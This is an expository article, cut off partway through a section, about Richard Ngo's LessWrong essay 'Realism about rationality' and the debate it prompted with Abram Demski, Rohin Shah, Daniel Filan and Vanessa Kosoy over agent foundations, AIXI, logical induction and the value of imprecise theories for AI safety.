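# Richard Ngo's Reassessment of "Realism about Rationality" in LessWrong's 2018 Review

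## The 2018 post and Abram Demski's criticism of it

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who later worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published the short essay "Realism about rationality" on LessWrong in September 2018. LessWrong is a forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, where members write about how to reason better and about the dangers of advanced AI. In the essay, Ngo named a mindset that he thought was common there but did not share. People with this mindset expect intelligence to have a clean theory, much as motion does.

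The disagreement mattered because it bore on agent foundations, a research programme that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky also founded, had pursued for years. The programme sought mathematical theories of what an agent is, how it should form beliefs and how it should choose. MIRI's researchers hoped these theories would give safe AI a basis. Ngo opened the essay by writing that his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to his scepticism about the mindset.

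### Momentum and fitness

Realism about rationality, which Ngo named by analogy with moral realism, is the mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and fitness because people use all three properties to describe and predict things. Physicists have a precise equation for momentum (mass times velocity, in the simplest case) and can prove things about it. Biologists rely on fitness just as heavily, but they have no simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, and Ngo did not expect anyone to find one. Working out an animal's fitness would require more or less a full description of its body, its genes and its surroundings.

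The argument depends largely on the phrase "more basic traits". Fitness can be roughly measured by counting descendants, and Ngo agreed in the comments that intelligence could similarly be defined as expected performance on a broad suite of tasks. But he doubted that there was a compact account of how that performance comes about.

He then listed nine ideas that seem natural to a realist. Some concern minds in general: that a simple yet powerful theory describes intelligence, that there is an "ideal" decision theory (one right set of rules for choosing between actions), and that artificial general intelligence will very likely be an "agent". Ngo did not consider AIXI a simple yet powerful theory of intelligence. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might inhabit, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected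 reward. No computer can run it. Ngo called it a brute-force approach, and thought it described intelligence no more simply and powerfully than physics describes biology.

A realist will also tend to think that Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data) are foundational for the theory of knowledge. Realists tend to believe that a body of evidence fixes one objectively right degree of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power, and that Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to humans. Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities, and whose current estimates are common knowledge between them, cannot hold different estimates. It is less obvious whether this has any bearing on ordinary human disagreements.

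The remaining ideas are mostly ethical. One is that morality is quite like mathematics, so some kinds of moral reasoning are just correct. Another is that contradictory preferences or beliefs are really bad. The usual argument is the money pump, in which somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up with the original item and less money. Ngo's realist objects to the contradiction even in a person who is very good at avoiding such traps. The last idea is that coherent extrapolated volition roughly makes sense. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected longer. It requires the reflection to converge on an answer that doesn't depend much on morally arbitrary details.

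Ngo wrote that the essay was meant to explain his position, not to justify it. He did not say that all nine ideas on his list were false or that the people who held them were dogmatic. He described himself as optimistic, based on the historical record, about using mathematics to describe things in general. He was less optimistic about using it to describe intelligent thought, whereas a realist would be more optimistic.

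Ngo did offer one consideration against realism, which is that the intelligence we know of is messy. This is true of human and animal brains, our concepts and inferences, and neural networks, the closest replica anyone had built. A realist can answer that human intelligence, though messy, copes with many domains it never evolved for, which suggests something general underneath. Ngo accepted that this supports realism, but added that an animal can also prove fit in an environment new to its species, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a formula. This comparison weakens the realist's evidence but adds little evidence against realism. In the comments, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pressed him on the fact that a tidy theory of a whole class is compatible with messy individual examples.

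Most of the essay's persuasive force comes from its discussion of extrapolation. In daily life, people model one another as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. Ngo asked what happens when someone extends this model to a much smarter being with the same beliefs and goals, or bases a moral theory on it. This might be like applying Newtonian physics in a relativistic world, which works well but breaks down in extreme cases, or like a caveman reasoning about outer space from his physical intuitions. Ngo also asked readers to reverse the popular image of conscious thought as a rider steering an elephant, and to see the elephant as the self and the rider as mostly inventing justifications. People who see themselves this way may feel less sure that their extrapolated wishes are well defined.

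The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend about morality, which Ngo reported in outline. Ngo said that evolution gave people a jumble of intuitions, so it is fine if their moral preferences contain some contradictions. The friend compared this to having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom, even though 51 is 3 times 17. Ngo answered that morality is more like taste in food. A person may want their tastes to be consistent, but may ignore that wish when the tastes are strong enough. The friend thought the contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if he were scaled up to run on a brain orders of magnitude larger. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent could still be weirdly modular, as humans are, and that there might be "no canonical way" to scale him up.

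That last remark goes further than the comparison with fitness. An animal's fitness is hard to calculate, but there may be no definite scaled-up Ngo, in which case there is no fact about what he would want on ideal reflection, however good the mathematics becomes. The 2018 essay contains both ideas, but Ngo did not distinguish them until his 2020 reply.

### An earlier version of the question

*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) asked a very similar question eight years before Ngo. He had not seen the paper when he wrote his post, and later added a pointer to it. The paper uses "intelligibility of intelligence" to mean the extent to which a few simple principles, like those of physics, can yield efficient algorithms for general intelligence without an accumulation of special-case solutions. It places John McCarthy, a founder of AI, at one end, because he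 thought the field might need a few Einsteins and Maxwells before it needed a Manhattan Project. It places the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby at the other, because they see the human mind as a Swiss army knife.

Unlike Ngo, Salamon and colleagues looked for evidence. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, as one would expect if evolution can make a cleverer animal by adding more of the same structure. Complex learning evolved separately in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it cannot be very hard to evolve. On the other hand, people are excellent at navigation and poor at long mental arithmetic, which suggests a set of specific abilities reused for other tasks. Some general-purpose learning algorithms fit in 100 lines of Python and predict any computable data source as well as any rival in the limit, but they need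 infinite computing power, so they don't settle the question for efficient algorithms. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence modestly favoured high intelligibility, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary.

The three, two of whom worked at MIRI, also explained why the question matters for safety, which Ngo had not done. They argued that the more intelligible intelligence is, the more likely it is that people can design AI transparent enough to be demonstrably safe. If intelligence is not very intelligible, they expected AI to be a black box, too complicated to prove things about or control in advance.

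### The 2018 Review

Posts that are exciting or controversial when they appear tend to get more upvotes and comments. Partly to correct for this, LessWrong's staff announced in *The LessWrong 2018 Review* that members would reassess the posts of 2018 and judge which had stood the test of time. Members with at least 1,000 karma, the site's measure of standing, could nominate posts from 20 November to 1 December 2019. Of more than 2,000 posts from 2018, 75, including Ngo's, received the two nominations needed to advance. Anyone could then write reviews, and *The Review Phase* encouraged authors to review their own posts in hindsight. The staff extended the review period two weeks past its planned end on 31 December because so many people travel over the holidays. The vote closed on 19 January 2020.

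Each voter had 500 points. *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* explains that the first vote for or against a post used one point, the second used two and the nth used n, so expressing a strong opinion used many points. *2018 Review*, which announced the results, reports that 59 of the 430 eligible members took part. "Embedded Agents", an introduction to agent foundations by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, came first, and "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Yudkowsky's defence of the same research, came second. Ngo's sceptical essay did not make the top 15.

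That ranking is poor evidence of what members thought of the essay, though. One voter spent 465 of 500 points on it, enough for exactly 30 votes against (1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465). The staff were confident that this was deliberate, because the automatic conversion from simple ratings could not have produced so large a number. They also estimated that a shift of 10 to 15 in a post's score moved it about ten places, so this one ballot may have lowered the essay by twenty places or more.

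### Demski's review

People who supported the essay valued it mainly for naming a disagreement. One called it a common crux between themselves and MIRI's side, meaning a belief that would change one's position if it changed. Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, had left a mildly critical comment in 2018 and was surprised to find it had become the top-voted comment. He then wrote a full review, which begins "I didn't like this post."

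Demski wrote that realism about rationality was not his crux, and that others who thought it was theirs were probably mistaken. He thought there was something like rationality realism, but that Ngo had failed to identify it and had produced a straw man. He mostly blamed the word "realism", whose meaning was unclear. In a later comment, he explained that tables and chairs are real although they have no precise mathematical model, so how real a thing is and how well mathematics can model it are separate questions. He expected agency to be closer to fitness than to momentum in how well mathematics can model it.

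In his review, Demski put his own position, and that of what he called the MIRI cluster, closer to "rationality is like fitness". If anything, he doubted the reality of fitness more than Ngo had. He wrote that, strictly speaking, an organism's fitness function does not exist, because each individual starts out in a slightly different place, nearer to different food sources, and so faces selection on different criteria. Yet evolutionary biologists still treat fitness as important and do not seem to care much exactly how real it is. Similarly, he argued, the kind of object rationality is matters to the theory of rationality, but matters much less to whether anyone needs the theory. He said that becoming thoroughly anti-realist about rationality would hardly change his view of MIRI's research, and that if Ngo's essay had persuaded many people that realism was the crux, it had quite plausibly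 made the discussion worse.

Demski made the positive case with an analogy to biology before Darwin. In the analogy, MIRI's side tells biologists they should want to invent the theory of evolution, because different kinds of animals have so much in common and somebody ought to explain why, while the other side says biologists don't need such a theory. The theory of evolution relies heavily on a "relatively unreal" concept, and Demski wanted to know the theory of that sort for rational agency, if there is one.

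As an answer to one way of reading Ngo, this succeeds. Suppose the reasoning goes: intelligence is like fitness, fitness has no equation, so a mathematical theory of intelligence is not worth seeking. Biology is a counterexample. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, gives the change in the average value of a trait z over one generation as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

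where w is fitness, w̄ is its average and the second term corrects for offspring that differ from their parents. Nobody needs a formula that derives w from an animal's anatomy. One measures it, or assumes it, and the mathematics goes through.

But Ngo had compared intelligence to fitness, which is a concept, while the biologists in Demski's analogy are looking for evolution, which is one of the most successful theories there is. When the safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned this change, Demski stood by it, saying that in calling rationality as real as reproductive fitness, he was claiming that "there's a theory of evolution out there." That is a much bigger claim than the one about fitness, and the example from biology cannot establish it, because many messy concepts never become part of a great theory, even though some do.

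The analogy also doesn't settle how such a theory would be useful. In the 2018 comments, Ngo had already granted that mathematical models of evolution are true, but objected that they "don't help you build better birds". A biologist can learn from them that sexual reproduction helps a species adapt faster. The counterpart for minds might be that agents with more computing power do better in novel environments, and he did not see how such conclusions would help with safety. Demski doesn't answer this objection in his review, and he and Shah later argued about it at length.

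It is also unclear how many people Demski was speaking for. In "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Yudkowsky had compared MIRI's research to working out gravitation before launching a rocket, an analogy very close to Ngo's example of momentum. More recently, Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares called intelligence "intelligible in principle" and compared AI today to alchemy before chemistry in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they care about the question because it bears on whether humanity could ever build a superintelligence without threatening its own survival. Salamon and colleagues had thought much the same in 2010. So people at MIRI have more than once tied the prospects for safety to how understandable intelligence is, which is at least close to where Ngo located the dispute. Demski could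 fairly reply that "understandable" is a much weaker claim than "like momentum", and chemistry does seem to fall between Ngo's two examples.

The charge of straw-manning looks too strong, since one of the essay's supporters wrote that Ngo had named a way of thinking they naturally fell into. Demski was right about the word "realism." A wiki page on the dispute is titled *Something like realism about rationality*, and the page explains that it says "something like" because the participants disagree even about what they are disagreeing about.

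## Ngo's 2020 reply: is perfect rationality a coherent idea?

Ngo replied in the same comment thread that Demski's review had helped him understand Demski's view and had exposed flaws in the essay. He tried to restate his point to account for those flaws. The main question became whether "perfect rationality" is a coherent idea at all, rather than whether intelligence has an equation.

### How a thing functions and what it is

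Ngo began by distinguishing understanding how something functions from understanding its nature. He admitted that his essay had conflated the two.

A biologist studies how fitness works by asking what an animal's organs or circulatory system contribute to its survival and reproduction. Some of this knowledge carries over to organisms that don't yet exist, and parts of it may be provable. Ngo guessed, for instance, that useful mathematics connects graph theory with the best way to wire up nerves. But the work stays close to concrete examples. The equivalent for intelligence would be some combination of cognitive science and machine learning.

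Understanding fitness means replacing a rough idea with a more exact one. Before Darwin, people who thought about fitness at all might have taken it to mean the number and quality of an organism's offspring. Evolutionary theory has a much more specific concept, which is mathematically linked to how common each gene variant is in a population.

Ngo acknowledged that momentum doesn't illustrate this distinction well, so he turned to electricity. Under Ohm's law, current equals voltage divided by resistance, so 12 volts across 4 ohms gives a current of 3 amperes. A person who has never heard of electrons can work this out. Georg Ohm published the law in 1827, seventy years before J. J. Thomson discovered the electron. Ngo thought the counterpart for intelligence might be theoretical research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

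But knowing that current is a flow of electrons helps with cases that look puzzling in terms of volts and ohms alone. Ngo gave no example, but one is an early vacuum tube, which passes current in only one direction because only its heated electrode gives off electrons. He concluded that people can learn a lot about how something functions without knowing its nature, but in the long run need to know its nature to understand really well how it functions.

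Ngo had thought MIRI's researchers were trying to understand how intelligence functions. He gathered from the review that they were first trying to understand its nature, and Demski's objection now made much more sense to him.

### The limiting case

Ngo still doubted MIRI's method. One way to look for the nature of intelligence is to analyse mathematically what happens as intelligence increases without limit. His examples were AIXI, decision theory and logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The approach reminded him of Einstein's thought experiments about ever higher speeds, which had worked very well for physics.

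To consider whether this approach would have worked for evolution, Ngo imagined a biologist who starts with a rough concept of fitness and analyses organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children. He wasn't sure this would have helped anyone discover evolution, since the key insights arguably came mainly from observing actual organisms. But he mentioned Thomas Malthus, who studied long-run population growth, as a possible counterexample.

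Malthus is a stronger counterexample than Ngo suggested. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, both credited him. Darwin calculated that a single pair of elephants, which are among the slowest-breeding animals, would have millions of descendants within a few centuries if nothing checked the population's growth. Something must therefore stop most potential descendants from being born or surviving. This is reasoning from an extreme case, but the case is a population that grows without checks, not a perfectly fit organism. Darwin also had years of observations to draw on.

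Ngo went further, and doubted that "perfect fitness" makes sense even to somebody who knows the theory of evolution. He gave no worked example, but it is easy to make one up. Suppose that a plant lives for one year and comes in two types. Type A leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while type B always leaves 2. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run growth rate is the geometric mean. If a fraction p of years are wet, the rates are:

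A: 3^p × 1^(1−p) = 3^p  B: 2

When half the years are wet, A grows by a factor of about 1.73 per generation, and B grows faster. When 90% are wet, A grows by a factor of about 2.69 and outgrows B. The two grow equally fast when about 63% of years are wet. The plants are the same in each case, so it makes sense to ask which type is fitter in a given climate, but neither is fitter in every climate. A type C that always leaves 3 offspring wouldn't be a perfect plant either, because a type D might leave 4. The supply of soil, water and light eventually limits the number of offspring, and that supply is also a fact about the environment.

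A realist could reply that the question has an exact answer once someone specifies the climate, or a probability for each possible climate. AIXI does something like this for minds by giving more weight to simpler environments. The difficulty then becomes choosing the weights, because an environment's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and no language is obviously the right one.

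I think the realist's better answer is that minds can adapt.

A plant that could foresee the weather, and follow A's strategy in wet years and B's in dry ones, would grow by about 2.45 per generation in the first climate and 2.88 in the second, more than either type in both climates. Foresight and flexibility help in most environments, so intelligence may extrapolate better than fitness does. The plant example shows how an ideal can fail to exist, but not that this is true of perfect rationality.

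### Two hypotheses in place of one

Ngo explained that he had written about "rationality" because the word suggests an ideal. People can say that X is more intelligent than Y without believing in perfect intelligence, but when they talk about rationality they usually assume that perfect rationality exists. He claimed that some concepts, mainly those nobody can formalise, become incoherent when people extrapolate them a long way. He said that only these incoherent extrapolations "aren't real", and denied that a concept is unreal just because nobody can formalise it.

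Ngo then proposed two definitions. The hypothesis that intelligence is intelligible concerns how lawlike the best description of how intelligence functions will be. Realism about rationality concerns how well defined intelligence is in the limit, which he identified with perfect rationality. The standard for "well defined" is the best understanding of the nature of intelligence that people will ever reach, so today's confusion doesn't refute realism, and nobody can settle the question soon.

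Two examples that Ngo didn't use show that either hypothesis can be true without the other. Arithmetic is lawlike, but there is no largest number. In chess, perfect play is well defined, because every position is either a forced win for one side or a draw, but nobody has a short description of how strong players choose their moves. If intelligence is like chess, Ngo's new realism is true, but the ideal may reveal little about how real agents think. So the coherence of the ideal doesn't settle whether it is worth studying.

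Ngo had conceded that his essay conflated two kinds of understanding, that he had misread MIRI's aim, and that he had been unclear about what "isn't real". He kept his doubts about MIRI's approach and his view that "something kind of like rationality realism" might be a crux. He also kept the essay's worry about extrapolation, which became his central claim. He added the distinction between function and nature, and the advice that the best way to find a theory of the nature of intelligence is to study how intelligence functions.

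### Logical induction and bounded reasoners

Like Ngo, Demski was inclined to be an anti-realist about the limit of perfect rationality, and he thought agent foundations might have emphasized it too much. His own recent posts on "partial agency", which Ngo had named as an exception, moved away from that emphasis. But he strongly disagreed with Ngo's treatment of logical induction. He thought its significant contribution was to make rationality more bounded, meaning suited to reasoners with limited computing power.

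The method comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) and addresses a gap in probability theory. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit can't be that sure, and probability theory provides no rule for what that reasoner should believe before calculating it.

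Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50% and will buy or sell shares at that price. A slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling in response to the prices.

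The logical induction criterion requires that no trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time can exploit the market. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, a common standard for efficient computation.) *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains exploitation in terms of the possible values of a trader's holdings, given what deduction has established so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, those values rise without limit but never fall without limit, so the trader risks a limited loss for an unlimited gain.

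Suppose the reasoner always prices a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader who sells it one share for each n will collect 50 cents every time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents per share. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits, the reasoner has to learn to price the shares at about 10 cents to avoid unlimited losses, and it can do this without calculating the digits first.

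Demski's reading fits the motivation for this criterion. The standard argument for the laws of probability is that a rational person's beliefs should not allow a Dutch book, a set of bets certain to lose money. The new criterion weakens this requirement by ruling out only exploitation that an efficient algorithm could carry out, so a reasoner can meet it without knowing every logical truth. It also constrains beliefs before the limit. Take the claims that a certain program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1. A reasoner who was coherent only in the limit could give both claims a probability of 100% until it ran the program. Reasoners that meet the criterion, called logical inductors, learn that such claims conflict, and many similar patterns, well before deduction can check the individual cases.

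Ngo's reading also has a basis. The criterion rules out only unlimited profits over an infinite time, so it allows any finite number of mistakes. If somebody altered a logical inductor's prices for the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the properties they prove hold only in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. Their algorithm is computable but uses its resources inefficiently, and it doesn't select which questions to work on. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The polynomial limit applies to the traders, and the reasoner setting the prices may need far more computing power than they do.

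So both readings describe the criterion accurately. But the criterion fits Ngo's new definition of realism rather badly, because many different sequences of prices satisfy it, so it doesn't single out one perfect reasoner. As Demski put it, logical induction treats rationality as a matter of how one improves rather than an ideal one approaches.

### Dragging the ideal down to Earth

Demski saw the same concern with limits in embedded agency, which he thought tied much of MIRI's research together. AIXI has unlimited computing power and stands outside its environment, somewhat like a person playing a video game. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than it, so the agent can't hold a complete model of the world, especially one that includes the agent itself. It has to reason well while leaving many consequences of its beliefs unexplored, a problem that logical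 induction partly addresses.

On this account, agent foundations researchers inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to break the idea down and fit it into the physical world. Demski admitted that the results were still far from realistic. Logical induction needs massive computing power, and reflective oracles, another MIRI idea, need an infinite amount. He said this was because researchers start with idealised rationality and try to "drag it down to Earth", though he added that this description felt a bit fake. He was also disappointed with his reply because it didn't adequately address Ngo's distinction between function and nature.

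Ngo liked the point about embedded agency but argued that if the starting point is incoherent, making it more realistic won't help much. He thought that if AIXI isn't useful to study, AIXItl probably isn't either, though he warned that he knew almost nothing about AIXItl. AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs up to length l and allows each at most t steps per action. Its computing time per action grows roughly as t × 2^l, so even a length limit of 100 bits would require about 10^30 × t steps.

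Demski agreed that AIXItl was the wrong approach, and compared it to stuffing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". He thought logical induction was better because making it computable meant solving a new set of interesting problems. But he defended the ideals themselves. Bayesian decision theory tells people to assign probabilities to outcomes, choose a quantity to count as utility and pick the action with the highest expected value. This can go wrong if the quantity is money, because a gambler who bets repeatedly may do better to maximise long-run growth, as in the plant example. Still, Demski thought the method was useful in many situations, and that probability theory was extremely useful to statisticians and in everyday thinking. AIXI adds a way to quantify Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and he considered this fruitful too.

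These examples count against Ngo's inference as a general rule, since an ideal can be useful even if nobody can achieve it. They are weaker evidence about superintelligent agents, because a statistician usually applies probability theory to a small, well-specified problem.

### The post Ngo promised

Ngo acknowledged that he hadn't yet made his argument thoroughly or compellingly, and said he was working on a post that would. The most likely candidate is *Against strong bayesianism*, which he had published by the end of April 2020. He doesn't seem to have identified it as the promised post, but its subject is very similar. In it, he argues against the view that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal of rationality that should inform how people think about less capable agents.

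The reply's main example is Blockhead, an imaginary AI proposed by the philosopher Ned Block that consists entirely of a gigantic lookup table. Ngo supposed that the table contained the best action for every sequence of inputs that could occur over a million years. Blockhead would then behave like an ideal superintelligence for a million years, but studying it would teach us little about thinking. Ngo argued that an ideal Bayesian has a similar problem. To consider every hypothesis, it has to simulate every logically possible universe, which is a different activity from reasoning, though it gives the same results in the infinite limit. In a footnote, he wrote that similar arguments probably applied to logical inductors, but he was less confident of this.

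This objection differs from the one in his reply to Demski. Blockhead's table is a coherent idea, and chess players already use small tables of this kind, which give perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The table is well defined but uninformative, so Ngo could accept realism in his 2020 sense and keep this argument against studying the ideal.

One commenter replied sarcastically that scientists would also have to give up thermodynamics, which studies the limit of infinitely many particles, and the standard analysis of algorithms, which studies the limit of large inputs. Another pointed to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine whose maximum efficiency is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures in kelvin. Between 600 and 300, for instance, no engine can turn more than half of the heat it absorbs into work. Nobody can build a Carnot engine, but engineers use it to learn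 what to aim for.

Ngo granted that the analysis of algorithms was an interesting case, since it wasn't obvious in advance that it would work so well. He didn't know of a general rule for telling useful abstractions from useless ones. He worried that when no abstraction has proved useful empirically, people overestimate the relevance of their best mathematics, because proofs are the only thing that looks like concrete progress. This warning is reasonable but weaker than the claim that the limit makes no sense. He also said he didn't have time for a thorough critique of the use of near-ideal models in AI safety research.

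In June 2020, *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020) summarised the public arguments about "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for much of this research. Ngo commented that he was very excited about conceptual work that could lead to imprecise theories of rationality and intelligence. He doubted that precise technical research was the way to reach them, and wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. He linked to his post on Bayesianism for some of the intuitions behind this view. He admitted that his criticisms had more than once missed what mattered to the people doing the research, and that he didn't know how much they would disagree with him now.

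## Can an imprecise theory of rationality help to make AI safe?

Ngo and Demski argued mainly about whether perfect rationality is a coherent idea. In the same thread, Rohin Shah argued that people would find at most an imprecise theory of rationality, and that it would probably do little for safety. Shah agreed that there was more to learn about ideal agents. He partly agreed that learning it would help people build AI they understood better, but he didn't expect this to happen in time to affect real systems. The best argument he knew for MIRI's confidence was realism about rationality, and he asked Demski for an argument that didn't depend on it.

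Demski answered mostly with pessimism about the alternatives. He thought people might well build powerful AI "blindly", by applying enormous computing power, but that nobody could align it with high confidence without understanding it better. He also doubted that the theory would arrive in time, but he was so pessimistic about a future without it that he worked on the assumption that it would. This explains why somebody might choose the research, but gives no reason to expect it to work.

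### Levels of abstraction

Shah observed that people build complicated things by stacking abstractions. A programmer who adds two whole numbers in Python can rely on getting their sum without thinking about how the computer stores them. In C, the programmer has to remember that an ordinary integer has a fixed size. Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, can give −2,147,483,648. Programmers call an abstraction leaky when its users still have to think about the details underneath. Shah argued that leaks do the most harm in large projects, because people have to explain every caveat to one another.

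Ngo concluded that people can build many layers only on abstractions that give very precise and accurate predictions, such as logic gates. Nobody could have built a search engine without logic gates, though nobody could explain one in terms of logic gates alone. An imprecise theory supports only conclusions that follow from it fairly directly. For example, natural selection explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, since the resistant bacteria survive and multiply.

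His argument about MIRI, which he held with weak confidence, has three premises:

- People can use a relatively imprecise theory to build things one level above it, but rarely things two or more levels above it.
- Real AGI systems are two or more levels above the theories MIRI works on.
- Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

Shah's levels ran from MIRI's theory to machine learning and then to AGI, though he admitted that these weren't exactly layers of abstraction. He was more hopeful about conceptual work on the safety of machine learning. It is also imprecise, but it deals directly with the systems people build, so one imprecise layer might be enough.

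He proposed that he and Demski really disagreed about whether any theory of rationality is "sufficiently precise to build hierarchies of abstraction". Demski accepted this as the crux and wrote that he might reply in more detail later. Someone eventually asked Demski whether he had, but got no answer in the thread.

### Error bars and security arguments

Demski had already given part of an answer, which was that biologists do build on fitness. The theory of kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. In its simplest form, a gene for helping spreads when

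rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses. Shah conceded that he had been ignoring work like this. He also allowed that a precise theory can have a messy input, as long as people can estimate it, and he thought Ngo's essay would have been better without fitness as its example.

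Demski also questioned whether safety requires precise predictions. People who secure computers don't usually need an exact model of the attacker, and a system that relied on one would probably be less secure. They want an argument that rests on few assumptions, each very likely. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people build. If that system is a level or more above an imprecise theory, the assumptions are hard to state and it is nearly impossible to be very confident in them.

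Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who had interned at MIRI but didn't work there, agreed that every extra level adds requirements that can fail, so the chance that nothing fails drops exponentially. He gave no figures, but for illustration, if a design has ten independent requirements and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

However, Filan thought engineers could allow for failures if a theory came with error bars. A computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers planned for that. In the made-up example, a design that can survive any one failure works about 91% of the time, and one that can survive any two works about 99%.

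Those improvements depend on the failures being independent, which they may not be in an AI. If an AI searches for plans that score well, and the scoring is wrong in a few places, the search will tend to find those places. Shah worried instead about error bounds. He would be surprised if theories of embedded rationality came with bounds narrow enough to be useful. As far as he knew, theories of how well deep learning systems handle new data had provided such bounds only in special cases far from the field's main successes.

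Filan also gave examples of imprecise theories that had been useful. Companies in developing countries become significantly more productive when they get management advice. The founders of the United States argued at length about how a state could protect liberty, and then built a government on their conclusions. He admitted that such theories aren't reliable enough for a strict security mindset. Shah agreed that the theories had been worth developing, but said the companies and the government were only one level above them.

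This reply exposes a weakness in Shah's argument, because he gave no rule for counting levels. Somebody could count several levels between a theory of management and a profitable factory. Without a rule fixed in advance, a defender of the argument can explain any success by saying the theory must have been close to the result.

Filan tried to count the levels more carefully by separating levels of abstraction from levels of implementation. As an example of abstraction, a decision theory might depend on logical induction, and a group of cooperating agents might depend on that decision theory. As an example of implementation, somebody has to implement the logical inductor as a machine learning algorithm, which runs on numerical software, which runs on hardware. Filan thought that most of the levels in MIRI's case were implementation, and that these were mostly unproblematic except for machine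 learning, which often lacked good theory. Shah replied that machine learning was basically the only level he was worried about. By this point they had narrowed the dispute considerably.

Shah also conceded that an imprecise theory can help when people need to get everything right the first time, which may be his most important concession for safety. He thought doctors would have discovered antibiotic resistance without the theory of evolution, but later and after more deaths. If AI improves in a sudden jump, and people have to solve safety before the jump, they can't gather as much evidence by experiment, so MIRI's approach looks better. Shah still wasn't convinced it was the right one.

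### Electromagnetism, fitness and liberalism

Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what an imprecise theory would be like. Filan, who believed in a form of realism about rationality, expected a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, whose equations are short but where someone still has to measure how a particular material responds to an electric field. He wrote that if he stopped believing in such a theory, he would be more interested in studying deep learning empirically and less interested in learning theory and AIXI. He later marked this comment as no longer endorsed.

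Demski, who still expected rationality to be more like fitness, pointed out that evolutionary models often assume generations never overlap and populations mate at random. These assumptions are false, but the mathematics is still useful. He suggested that Ngo should have contrasted momentum with something from social psychology, such as the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present.

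Filan then explained that he had been imagining the alternative to realism as a world where theories of rationality are only about as precise as theories of liberalism, or of why England had an industrial revolution when it did. Demski rejected that picture too, and agreed that it would make a big difference to research if it were true. When pressed, Filan wasn't sure whether the theory of rationality would end up closer to electromagnetism or to population genetics.

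Shah had also been thinking of something like liberalism. Filan had praised Ngo's essay for naming a way of thinking he naturally fell into. Two months later, he wrote in a review that it had been important for something like the essay to exist, but that the essay itself was "not fit for purpose". He, Shah and Demski had had a long discussion about a disagreement that arose at least partly because they meant different things by realism. The discussion supports his verdict, since Demski could deny that rationality was like momentum and still share Filan's view of what would follow if theories of rationality were as loose as theories of liberalism.

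They did disagree about AIXI. AIXI gives each environment a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. K depends on the programming language, but attaching a translator converts a program from one language to another, so the shortest programs in the two languages never differ in length by more than the translator's length. With a 1,000-bit translator, though, the weights can still differ by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301.

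A system that only makes predictions can overcome a bad starting point with enough data, but an agent may not get that data. Suppose that, in the agent's language, the shortest programs describe worlds where any unfamiliar action leads to permanent disaster. The agent may never try an unfamiliar action, and so never learn that it was wrong.

Filan was "quite troubled" by this dependence and hoped for a way around it. Demski thought that any realistic theory of bounded rationality would have to depend on the hardware as well. He concluded that they disagreed greatly about how subjective a theory of rationality should be. If Demski is right, a theory could be precise and still describe a different ideal agent for each language or machine.

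### Vanessa Kosoy's argument from Occam's razor

Kosoy made the most ambitious case for a neat theory. She pointed out that even momentum isn't well defined in every curved spacetime, and that scientists build successful mathematical models on fuzzy concepts such as atoms, fitness and demand. She therefore didn't think Ngo's comparison made sense, though she was willing to defend the claim that some aspects of rationality are more like momentum.

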